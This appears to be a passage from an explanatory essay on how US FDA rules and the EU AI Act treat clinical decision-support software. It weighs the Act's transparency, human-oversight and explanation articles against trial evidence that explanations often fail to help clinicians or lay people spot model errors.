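In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on the exemption in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The 2022 version recommended describing the software's logic, data and validation results in plain language. It also classed alarms for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis as devices, partly because clinicians have too little time to review the basis for an alarm.

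The evidence supports the FDA's caution about urgent alarms, but gives less support to the assumption that professionals who can see the basis for a recommendation will catch its mistakes. Hospital clinicians' accuracy still fell nine points with the biased model when they saw image explanations, although that kind of software falls outside the exemption. The assumption is more reasonable for a program that matches a patient's record to a published guideline, because a doctor can read the guideline and check the match. A SHAP chart would show her how the model reached its score but wouldn't let her judge whether the recommendation was medically sound.

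Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include those for emergency triage, to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. These requirements were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

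*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the Act as requiring any clinical AI system to explain its reasoning process to users. Article 13 is less specific. It requires instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A hospital could arguably meet it with good documentation and no explanation method, which fits the trial evidence better than a duty to explain every alarm would. Article 14 is harder to defend on that evidence, because a clinician with the power to overrule a model may still be unable to tell when she should, and telling her about over-reliance may not prevent it.

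Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. This right is meant to let a person contest a decision, not to help an expert make it, so the weak results of the trials are no argument against it. But the person who receives the explanation is usually a lay person, and the lay participants in the dermatology study were the ones who found wrong explanations most convincing.
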